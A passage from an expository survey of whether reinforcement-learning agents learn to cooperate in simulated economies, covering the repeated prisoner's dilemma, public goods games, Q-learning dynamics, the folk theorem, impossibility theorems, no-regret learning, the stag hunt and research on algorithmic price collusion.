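# Can reinforcement-learning agents reliably learn to cooperate in simulated economies?

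## Repeated games, independent learning and what "reliably" means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In a simulated economy, several agents learn at the same time. They may be firms that set prices, neighbours who share a fishery, or the workers and the tax authority of a model country. Each agent has its own reward, which depends partly on what the others do.

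The dependence often takes the form of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Agents that learn in such a game may settle on an outcome that is good for all of them or bad for all of them. Two small games show both possibilities.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story of the prisoners, who can stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff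 listed first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the game lasts one round. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, those payoffs are 1 and 0. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and each gets 1.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is the only one in a single round, because in each of the other three outcomes at least one player would do better by switching to defection.

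An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change can improve it for one player without making another worse off. The equilibrium, mutual defection, is not efficient, since mutual cooperation would give both players 3. Mutual cooperation is efficient, but either player could gain 2 by defecting, so it is not an equilibrium. Welfare, the sum of all players' rewards, is 6 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection, so two agents that have "converged to equilibrium" in this game have reached the lowest total in the table.

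Welfare in this sense covers only the players. When the players are firms that keep their prices high, they cooperate at their customers' expense.

### Repetition and the threat of punishment

The incentives change when the same two players meet repeatedly, with no known last round. (If they knew which round was last, both would defect in it, so neither would have anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first round.) Future rewards now count, but for less than present ones. The discount factor, γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward that comes one step later. An agent with γ near 0 is impatient, while one with γ near 1 values a reward at the next step almost as much as one now.

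Let both players follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sums by 1 − γ gives the condition under which cooperation pays at least as well:

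3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, that is, γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Garrido-Merchán calculates the values around the threshold. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67. At γ = 0.5, both are worth 6.0, and at γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5.

The threat also has to be credible. If punishing would hurt the punisher, an opponent could defect and expect to go unpunished. Grim trigger's threat is credible because, once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and defecting is the best reply to that. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it remains a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, and grim trigger meets this condition whenever γ is at least 0.5. It is also a cooperative equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium of the repeated game that gives every player more than the single-round equilibrium does.

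When the threatened punishment is milder, players must be more patient for cooperation to last. Under tit-for-tat, a player copies the opponent's last move, so a single defection is punished for only one round. An opponent can exploit this by alternating between defection and cooperation, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. At γ = 0.6, alternating yields 7.81, more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation. It is no longer better once γ reaches two thirds.

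Both strategies need memory. An agent that cannot condition its move on earlier rounds cannot punish defection, so two such agents face the same incentives as in a single round. Memory and patience make cooperation possible but not inevitable, because "always defect" remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game at every value of γ. Patient players have a vast range of equilibria (the folk theorem gives the exact result). The definitions above do not single one out, and which one a pair of agents reaches depends on how they learn.

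### The public goods game

With more than two players the usual test case is the public goods game. Take four players who each receive 10 units and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players share it equally, whoever paid in. A player who contributes c when the pot holds C in all ends the round with

10 − c + 1.6 × C/4.

If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 40 becomes 64 and each player gets 16, compared with 10 each if everyone keeps everything. If one player free-rides by keeping everything while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends up with 22, made up of the 10 they kept and 12 from the pot, and the contributors get 12 each.

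The multiplier creates the dilemma, because each unit contributed adds 1.6 to the group's total but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) explains that, in general, contributing nothing is the equilibrium as long as the multiplier is smaller than the number of players, though the group does best when everyone gives the maximum. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes 1.6 as the typical multiplier, and *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same four-player game with 20 units per player.

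Permanent punishment can sustain cooperation here as well. If all four players stop contributing for good once anyone free-rides, a free-rider gets 22 once and 10 in each later round, instead of 16 every round. Cooperation therefore holds if γ ≥ (22 − 16)/(22 − 10), which happens to be 0.5 again.

### How the agents learn

The calculations so far assume players who know the payoffs and can reason about threats. A reinforcement learner starts with neither and has only its own experience of which results followed which actions.

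Q-learning is the simplest method in wide use. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every situation s and action a: its running estimate of the long-run value of taking that action there. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma the situation is usually what both players did in the previous round, which gives the agent the one step of memory it needs for punishment. After each round, in which it took action a, received reward r and arrived in situation s′, the agent corrects one entry:

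Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, and α, the learning rate, fixes how far the agent moves towards the fresh one. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry. With a small probability ε it explores by acting at random.

Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.1. A first round of mutual cooperation raises the estimate for cooperating to 0.3, and a first defection against a cooperator raises the estimate for defecting to 0.5. The later losses from defecting can affect the estimate only through the γ term, after the agent has experienced the aftermath often enough to estimate its value. Early experience therefore favours defection even when a cooperative equilibrium exists.

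Exploration can also keep an agent from learning to cooperate. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) sets a Q-learner against an opponent with a fixed grim-trigger strategy. The learner's best reply changes from constant defection to cooperation at exactly the threshold derived above. But the learner chooses at random while it gathers experience, and its first defection makes the opponent defect permanently. After that, the learner can no longer sample mutual cooperation and learn its value.

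In policy-gradient methods, the agent's policy is a formula, typically a neural network, that turns a situation into probabilities for each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, so actions that turned out well become more probable. Many versions add a second network, the critic, which estimates how good each action is, and training uses those estimates to update the first network. Q-learning with a table changes one entry at a time, whereas changing one parameter of a policy network shifts the policy in many situations at once. The agent can therefore generalise to situations it has hardly met, which can help or hurt its performance.

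Both methods come from single-agent problems with fixed rules. The easiest way to use them with several agents is independent learning, in which each agent updates its own policy from its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared such "independent learners" with agents that track what their partners do. They also pointed out that each agent's environment is non-stationary, meaning that it keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. The usual guarantee that Q-learning finds the right values therefore no longer holds. For example, an agent may learn that cooperating earns 3, but once its partner has discovered defection, the same action earns 0.

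Agents can fail to cooperate even when their interests don't conflict. Claus and Boutilier also tested games in which both agents receive the same reward. In one of them, two combinations of actions gave both agents 10, but both were penalized if one agent chose its action from the first combination and the other chose its action from the second. When the penalty was 100, random early play made these actions look terrible, and the agents were almost certain to settle on a safe but inferior combination. Failure to cooperate can therefore come from poor coordination as well as from the temptation to defect, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

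In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version in which both players act from a single table, so every update changes both. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it also removes much of what makes cooperation hard, because neither player has to adjust to a partner that learned something different. A result from self-play therefore does not automatically carry over to agents that learn separately.

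### Why high rewards are not enough

Two learners that both earn close to 3 a round have not necessarily learned to cooperate, because their rewards don't show whether either could gain by defecting. Consider two pairs with γ = 0.9. In one, both agents follow grim trigger; in the other, both cooperate whatever happens. Every agent in both pairs earns 3 a round, with a discounted value of 30. Switching to permanent defection would earn an agent 14 against a grim-trigger partner but 50 against an unconditional cooperator, so only the grim-trigger pair is in equilibrium.

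Learners do end up in such positions. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-round game in which cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Defection is the only equilibrium, but Q-learners that start with optimistic estimates can cooperate most of the time if their exploration rate ε stays below 1 − √(c/b). When b is four times c, this limit is 0.5. The agents cooperate because they explore too little to correct their biased estimates, and the cooperation vanishes above the limit. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) points out that high prices set by algorithms may also simply reflect a failure to learn the best strategy.

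### Five tests of reliability

Showing that agents reliably learn to cooperate takes more than one kind of check, and the most basic is the share of training runs that succeed. Training involves chance, so researchers repeat it, starting each run from a different random number. Each run is called a seed, after that number. Averages over seeds can mislead. An average reward of 2 a round in the prisoner's dilemma may mean that every pair cooperates some of the time, or that half the pairs always cooperate and half never do. Across 100 seeds of one pricing simulation, Frick found that firms captured between 10% and 60% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

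Sensitivity to settings matters just as much, because cooperation that appears only in a narrow range of settings is a weak basis for predictions about other systems. Garrido-Merchán remarks that an experimenter who sees defection at a discount factor of γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the threshold of 0.5 and learned little about the algorithm. Memory, learning rate and exploration can have equally large effects. In Bertrand and colleagues' analysis, even the starting values of the table help determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

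Deviation tests address the problem of the two identical pairs. The experimenter stops the learning, makes one agent depart from its learned behaviour, and checks whether it gains. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined 1,024 pairs of Q-learning price-setters. A one-round price cut did not raise profits in 92% of the pairs, which suggests deterrence, but the best possible deviation against each frozen partner raised profits by 17.5% on average. Showing that one crude deviation fails is much weaker evidence of deterrence than showing that the best one fails.

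Most economic settings have more than two players, and larger groups make cooperation harder for learners because every player explores. If each player free-rides by accident in 5% of rounds, a group of four has at least one slip in about 19% of rounds and a group of twenty in about 64%. Under grim trigger, one slip is enough to end cooperation. In theory, without these slips, group size matters less. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, the discount factor needed for permanent punishment to work is 0.25 with two players and 0.5 with four, and it never rises above 0.625 however large the group. Some games also limit how large a cooperating group can be. Geng and colleagues analyse a public goods game in which free-riding can degrade the common resource and lower the multiplier. If the multiplier is 3 in good times and 1.5 in bad, and γ is 0.9, their formula allows stable unconditional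 cooperation only in groups of up to four.

Agents that trained together may have learned a private convention, and all of these checks can be run without pairing them with anyone else. Researchers therefore also pair agents from separate training runs, which is called cross-play, or match them with fixed strategies or people. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-paired their price-setting agents with agents trained the same way in other runs, the margin by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%.

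## What theory guarantees about learning in repeated games

Experiments show how often particular agents cooperate, while theorems can cover whole classes of agents at once. But proving that a cooperative equilibrium exists does not prove that agents will learn to play it. Game theorists know almost exactly when cooperative equilibria exist. Whether learning converges depends on the type of game. Much less is known about which equilibrium the agents reach when it does, and this matters because the repeated prisoner's dilemma has bad equilibria as well as good ones.

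### What the folk theorem allows

The folk theorem uses minimax values and feasibility to describe the payoffs that equilibria of a repeated game can produce. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to if the player responds as well as possible. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, it is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players could produce it by mixing the outcomes of single rounds, for example by alternating between them.

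Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the version of the theorem for players who discount the future. For any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of two players strictly more than their minimax value, if the discount factor γ is below 1 but close enough to it, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs. (The average is the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ, so a payoff of 3 in every round averages 3.) The players must observe each other's past actions and share a random signal, such as a public coin toss. Without the signal, they can still get as close to the target payoffs as they like.

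The proof constructs an equilibrium in which both players follow the agreed pattern until someone deviates. They then hold each other to their minimax values for a fixed number of rounds before returning to the pattern. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. The punishment is long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but short enough that players do better by completing it than by restarting it.

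With three or more players, the theorem also needs the set of eligible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the group can reward each punisher separately. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game that fails this condition because everyone always receives the same payoff. Each player's minimax value is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

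In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem allows equilibria in which each player earns 3, but also equilibria in which one earns 4.3 and the other 1.01. As Garrido-Merchán points out, we therefore learn almost nothing from being told that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game. We can rule out payoffs below 1 and combinations that no play could produce, such as 4.9 for one player and 1.01 for the other. But the agents could be cooperating, one could be exploiting the other, or both could be defecting forever.

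The theorem also applies only to players who are patient enough, which complicates comparisons between experiments. No punishment in this game is harsher than permanent defection, so below γ = 0.5 no pair of strategies can sustain uninterrupted mutual cooperation. This threshold is why the same learner in the previous section can defect at γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6. Garrido-Merchán adds that access to shared randomness also changes the set of equilibria, so a fair comparison of two learning algorithms has to hold patience, memory and access to shared randomness fixed.

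At γ = 0.4, steady cooperation fails, but permanent defection is still not the only equilibrium. Suppose the players take turns defecting while the other cooperates, and both defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0, then 5, then 0 and so on, worth 5γ/(1 − γ²). Defecting instead is worth 1/(1 − γ), so cooperating is at least as good once γ reaches 0.25. At γ = 0.4, the player who cooperates first gets a discounted average of 1.43 per round and the other gets 3.57, both more than the 1 from mutual defection.

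### Why a moving partner breaks the convergence proof

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner in a fixed environment finds the right values. The proof carries over to a repeated game if the partner's strategy never changes. For a partner who plays tit-for-tat and a discount factor of γ = 0.6, Garrido-Merchán calculates that the learner's position is worth 7.81 when the partner is about to cooperate and 4.69 when the partner is about to defect. In the first case, defecting gives 5 plus 0.6 × 4.69, which is 7.81. In the second, cooperating gives 0 plus 0.6 × 7.81, which is 4.69, because the partner will cooperate in the next round.

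The proof depends on such equations having exactly one solution. If the agent replaces every estimate with the immediate reward plus γ times its best estimate for the next situation, the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.6, an error of 5 falls to at most 3, then to at most 1.8, and so on towards zero. Q-learning updates one estimate at a time, moving it only part of the way towards a noisy replacement value. The noise averages out if the learning rate declines at a suitable pace and the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

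Suppose the partner also learns, and switches from tit-for-tat to permanent defection. The learner's position is then worth 2.5 in both situations. Its errors still shrink, but relative to a different solution. As the learner adapts, its behaviour changes, which changes the values the partner is trying to estimate. The last step of the proof fails because there is no longer a fixed solution to measure the errors against.

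The single-agent proof requires a declining learning rate, but this decline makes an agent slow to react when its partner changes. If the agent gives each new result a weight of one over the number of visits, a new result counts for only 0.1% after 1,000 visits. Training on stored experience causes a similar problem, because the partner no longer behaves as it did in the stored rounds. Claus and Boutilier note that ordinary Q-learning can still succeed if every agent's strategy eventually settles, but a convergence proof would have to establish that the strategies do settle.

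### Impossibility theorems

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that a large class of learning rules cannot always converge to a Nash equilibrium. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoff functions, though they may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's actions. Independent learners meet this condition because they learn from their own rewards.

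In one example, three players each have two actions, and each wants to choose differently from the next player in the circle. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks each action half the time. Suppose the other two players do this, but player 1's probability is slightly off, say 0.52. A small change to player 3's payoffs would make this point the equilibrium, and a rule that always converges would then have to leave player 1 there. Since player 1 cannot tell the two games apart, it must also stay there in the original game, so it never corrects its small errors.

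The same holds for all three players, so the matrix that describes how small deviations grow or shrink has zeros along its diagonal. Its eigenvalues, the growth rates of deviations, therefore add up to zero. This means they can't all have negative real parts, as stability would require.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that react only to the current strategies and must work for every game close to the example. Relaxing these assumptions helps. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, found that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium (one without randomised actions) with probability 1 whenever the game has one. One round of memory is not enough. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) explains why, using much the same argument about games that a player cannot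 tell apart. A player who is already replying optimally must keep the same action, so play can get trapped among outcomes that never lead to the equilibrium. The successful rules search for an equilibrium, and the result does not imply that they find one quickly. The equilibria they find are also those of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to uncoupled rules. It proves that in a two-player game with three actions each, described by Kohlberg and Mertens in 1986, no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule converges to the set of equilibria from every starting point, even if the rule uses both players' payoffs. The game's equilibria form a closed loop inside a space of strategies that has no holes. If every starting point led to the loop, the loop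 and the space would have the same topological structure. They don't, so some starting points must lead elsewhere. A version of the result holds for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than about 0.09 by changing strategy alone, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. This version also covers a whole region of games around the example.

The result is narrower than it sounds. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain that the exact version needs both an unusual game, whose loop of equilibria depends on numerical coincidences in the payoffs, and a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, players can simply pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But they have to compute the equilibrium first, and computer scientists know of no efficient way to do that in general. Biggar and colleagues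 conjecture that for every rule guaranteed to converge in all games, even a single step would be too hard to compute. They proved this for two families of rules and left the general case open.

The theorems rule out a method that works in every game, but they don't show that agents fail in the prisoner's dilemma. Hart and Mas-Colell list several kinds of game in which uncoupled rules do converge, including games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding inferior actions. The one-round prisoner's dilemma is one of these games, and the rules converge to mutual defection in it.

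### No-regret learning and what it overlooks

A weaker goal than equilibrium is achievable in every finite one-round game that players repeat. After T rounds, a player's regret is the difference between what its best single action would have earned and what it did earn:

max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where aₜ is the player's action in round t, bₜ is what the others did, and u is the payoff. A learning rule has no regret if the average regret per round goes to zero (or below) whatever the others do. One such rule, multiplicative weights, keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with those totals.

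If all players use no-regret rules, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is one, but the set is usually larger because the players' actions may be correlated. The guarantee concerns averages over time, and Milionis and colleagues cite cases in which the average converges while the players' strategies cycle or behave chaotically.

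In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the set contains only mutual defection. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating, and against a defector it earns 1 more, so every round of cooperation adds at least 1 to a player's regret. A player who cooperates in a share x of rounds therefore has an average regret of at least x, which can approach zero only if x does.

Regret can be misleading in repeated games because its formula holds the partner's actions bₜ fixed, ignoring how the partner would react. Suppose a learner cooperates with a grim-trigger partner for 100 rounds and earns 300. Because the partner cooperated every time, the formula credits constant defection with 500, so the regret is 200. But the partner would have defected from the second round on, and constant defection would have earned only 5 + 99 = 104. A learner who defects throughout earns that 104 and has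 no regret, since defection was the best reply to everything the partner did. By this measure, the learner who earned 104 did better than the one who earned 300. Policy regret accounts for the partner's reactions, but an agent cannot calculate it from a single history without knowing how the partner would have responded to other actions.

### Equilibrium selection in the stag hunt

Even agents with no temptation to cheat may settle on the worse of two equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

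| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Both earn more if they both hunt stag, but hunting stag is riskier. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is better only if p is above 3/4. A partner that is still choosing at random hunts stag half the time, so a learner earns an average of 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and its early experience favours hare.

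Noise later in learning also favors the hare equilibrium. Suppose each hunter responds to the partner's last 20 moves, and each move has a 5% chance of being a mistake. A hunter gives up on stag after seeing at least 6 hares in 20 moves, which happens by accident in about one window in 3,000. A hunter gives up on hare only after seeing at least 16 stags, and the probability of that many mistakes is below one in 10¹⁷. The pair will therefore eventually leave the stag equilibrium and practically never return. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. Garrido-Merchán finds that in log-linear learning, a standard model of noisy choice, agents spend 99.995% of their time in the equilibrium worth 3 when noise is low.

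The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure if each player chooses once between grim trigger and constant defection. At γ = 0.6, two grim-trigger players average 3 each and two defectors average 1 each. When the two strategies meet, the defector averages 2.6 and the grim-trigger player 0.6. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice only if the partner is at least 50% likely to use it too. The required probability is (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1), which is 69% at γ = 0.55 and 6% at γ = 0.9. When γ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium but defection is the safer choice. Real learners don't choose between two complete strategies, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that cooperation may be hard to learn even when γ is well above the threshold at which it becomes possible.

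### Games in which independent learning converges

Convergence is easiest to prove in potential games. In these games, whenever one player alone switches action, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A switch that improves the player's payoff therefore also raises the potential, so all players are in effect trying to increase the same function. Garrido-Merchán reports that several simple learning rules converge to Nash equilibria in such games. Independent policy-gradient learning also converges to Nash equilibria in Markov potential games, a version in which the players' situation can change.

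The outcome with the highest potential may have low welfare. The one-round prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. If its potential is 0 for mutual cooperation, it is 2 when one player defects and 3 when both do, so learning leads to mutual defection, the outcome with the lowest welfare. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, each unit contributed raises welfare by 0.6 and lowers the potential by 0.6, so the potential is highest when nobody contributes. The stag hunt also has a potential, which is 3 when both players hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise. Log-linear learning favours the outcome with the highest potential, so it ends up with both players hunting hare.

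In fully cooperative games, where all agents receive the same reward, the potential is the reward itself and the best outcome is always an equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier found that independent Q-learners converge in simple games of this kind, provided they increasingly exploit what they have learned. When two matching choices each gave a reward of 10 and mismatches gave 0, the agents reached each matching choice in about half of the trials. If the agents only explored at random, they learned to value both actions at 5 and had no basis for coordinating. Agents that tracked their partner's choices did little better than those that ignored them. Claus and Boutilier's game with penalties also showed that convergence does not guarantee the best equilibrium.

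In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) connected learning with the folk theorem. They showed that sufficiently patient players with a long enough but finite memory can come arbitrarily close, in equilibrium, to any feasible payoffs above a version of the minimax value that excludes randomised punishments. These equilibria are strict, meaning that any player who deviates does worse. They also proved that independent Q-learners who start close enough to such an equilibrium, with small enough learning rates, keep playing it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A similar result holds for a family of policy-gradient methods.

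The theorem's guarantee depends on learners starting "close enough" to an equilibrium. For example, when γ = 0.6 and agents remember one round, one strict equilibrium is to cooperate if both players cooperated last time and otherwise defect. After mutual cooperation, its Q-values are 7.5 for cooperating and 6.5 for defecting; after any other outcome, they are 1.5 and 2.5. Constant defection is also a strict equilibrium, with Q-values of 1.5 and 2.5 after every outcome. The two Q-tables differ in only two of their eight entries, and learners that start near either one tend to stay there. The theorem does not cover learners that start from a table of zeros.

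Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that independent learners can reach high prices without communicating, "making algorithmic collusion an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning". Their proof supports the claim that such outcomes are stable once learners get near them. How often learners get near them depends on the size of each equilibrium's basin of attraction (the set of starting points that lead to it), a question they leave to future work.

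### Algorithms that aim for cooperation

The alternative is to build the target into the algorithm. Littman and Stone devised an efficient procedure for finding an equilibrium in any two-player repeated game where players care about long-run averages. It looks for a mutually beneficial pattern of play and supports it with the threat of punishment, as in the folk theorem. These threats make an equilibrium easier to find than in a single round. However, the procedure needs both players' payoffs as input, and independent learners don't have that information.

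Another difficulty is that whoever chooses the algorithm may prefer a more selfish one. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore proposed the learning equilibrium. The players are the people or firms that deploy the agents, and their "actions" are learning algorithms. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither party would gain by submitting a different one. This is a stricter test than whether the agents' final strategies are in equilibrium, because a rival algorithm might exploit the learning process itself (opponent shaping, covered in a later section, does this on purpose).

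Brafman and Tennenholtz's approach works out the cooperative strategies before deployment. Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to environments the agents don't know beforehand. Their algorithm divides time into blocks. If the partner followed the cooperative algorithm throughout a block, the agent spends part of the next block learning a policy that maximises joint welfare and the rest using it. If the partner deviated, the agent instead learns and uses a punishment policy for one block. Clifton and Riché proved that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium and converge to a policy pair that is at least locally optimal for welfare.

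The proof assumes that each agent can check whether its partner's actions match the cooperative algorithm, that both parties use the same measure of welfare, and that the share of time spent learning shrinks toward zero. It also assumes that only long-run average rewards count, so temporary losses do not lower an agent's overall payoff. In their experiments, Clifton and Riché replaced the perfect check with a statistical test of the partner's behaviour. Two agents with this algorithm learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When one was paired with an ordinary independent learner, it detected the lack of cooperation and punished it, and both ended up defecting.

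## Learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that researchers can prove how some learners behave and then check the proofs by simulation. In early simulations by Sandholm and Crites (1996), Q-learners played the game against each other, and those with no memory of earlier rounds always learned to defect. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) reviews other early experiments on similar games. Agents usually defected in those too, although agents with memory mostly cooperated in one game close to a prisoner's dilemma.

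Waltman and Kaymak had seen Q-learners cooperate in a simulated oligopoly, which a short argument for mutual defection appeared to rule out. According to the argument, if every agent's strategy settles, each agent faces a fixed environment, in which Q-learning finds the best reply. Learners that converge must therefore converge to a Nash equilibrium, and the only one for players without memory is mutual defection.

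They looked for the flaw in an extreme case, with a learning rate of 1 and very little exploration. An agent's estimate for an action is then the payoff it got the last time it took that action. The chance that an agent tries the action with the lower estimate falls exponentially with the gap between the two estimates.

With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that are cooperating each estimate cooperation at 3 and defection at 1, their payoff when both last defected. If one agent now tries defecting, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0, so both defect in the next round and get 1. The first agent still estimates cooperation at 3, so it cooperates again, but its partner defects and it gets 0. Both agents now estimate cooperation at 0, so they keep defecting, and after one round both estimate defection at 1. A lone attempt to cooperate earns 0 again, so they return to cooperation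 only if both try it in the same round.

Leaving cooperation thus takes one mistake that looks 2 points worse, while leaving defection takes two simultaneous mistakes that each look 1 point worse. Waltman and Kaymak proved that the agents end up cooperating if the payoff gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is more than twice the gap between mutual defection and cooperating alone. If it is less than twice as large, they end up defecting. In the textbook game it is exactly twice as large, so a payoff of 3.1 for mutual cooperation would be enough to make them cooperate. If agents instead explored at a fixed rate, however bad the other action looked, one mistake would always be more likely than two, and they would mostly defect.

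### Cooperation without memory or threats

More realistic learning rates can also produce cooperation between agents without memory. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza attribute this cooperation to errors that the two agents make at the same time, an effect they call spontaneous coupling.

While both agents cooperate, each one's estimate for cooperating stays close to the payoff from mutual cooperation. Each occasionally tries defecting and earns a high payoff, so the estimate for defecting rises until one agent switches. The other soon switches too, and both then earn the low payoff from mutual defection. Their estimates for defecting fall quickly because they defect in almost every round. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change because they rarely cooperate, so those estimates still reflect the period when both cooperated. Once the estimate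 for defecting drops below the estimate for cooperating, the agents return to cooperating and the cycle repeats.

Each agent explores independently, but its payoffs depend on both agents' actions, so the errors in their estimates are correlated. In effect, an agent compares the payoff from mutual cooperation with the payoff from mutual defection. It needs instead to compare its two actions against the same action by its partner, and defection always has the higher payoff in that comparison.

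A formula from Geng and colleagues shows how strong the effect can be in their one-round game, where a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b. When b is 2 and c is 1, agents with optimistic starting estimates rate cooperation above defection about 99% of the time at an exploration rate of 1%, and about 83% of the time at 20%. The effect disappears when the exploration rate is above roughly 29%, the limit given in the first section.

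This cooperation is not an equilibrium, because defecting earns c more in every round and a partner without memory cannot punish it. The argument about convergence still holds, since these agents never settle on a fixed pair of actions.

Banchio and Mantegazza found that whether coupling occurs depends on how quickly an algorithm learns about each action. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it took, so it learns slowly about actions it seldom takes. If an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example by also working out what the other action would have earned, its estimate for cooperating no longer stays outdated, and it learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The same coupling can keep prices high in some simulated markets, which the next section covers.

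### What one round of memory adds

Agents that remember the previous round can punish defection, so they can cooperate in equilibrium. Bertrand and colleagues study Q-learners that choose between cooperating (C) and defecting (D) after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. They look for fixed points, which are Q-tables whose entries match the payoffs the players get when both follow the table. When both players use the same strategy, there are three such fixed points. The table below lists them, along with a fourth strategy, lose-shift, that learners pass through while learning.

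| Previous round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | D | C | C | D |
| Both defected | D | D | C | C |
| One of each | D | D | D | D |
| Fixed point? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Win-stay, lose-shift, which the paper also calls Pavlov, repeats its last action if that earned one of the two higher payoffs and switches if it earned one of the two lower ones. Tit-for-tat is not a fixed point. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting. A patient player would do better to end this by cooperating, and an impatient one to defect throughout.

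Cooperation recovers from mistakes much faster under win-stay, lose-shift than under grim trigger. If each player makes a mistake in 0.5% of rounds, two win-stay, lose-shift players cooperate in about 98% of rounds, because after one player's mistake they both defect once and then return to cooperation. Two grim-trigger players cooperate for about 100 rounds on average and then defect for about 40,000, until both cooperate by mistake in the same round.

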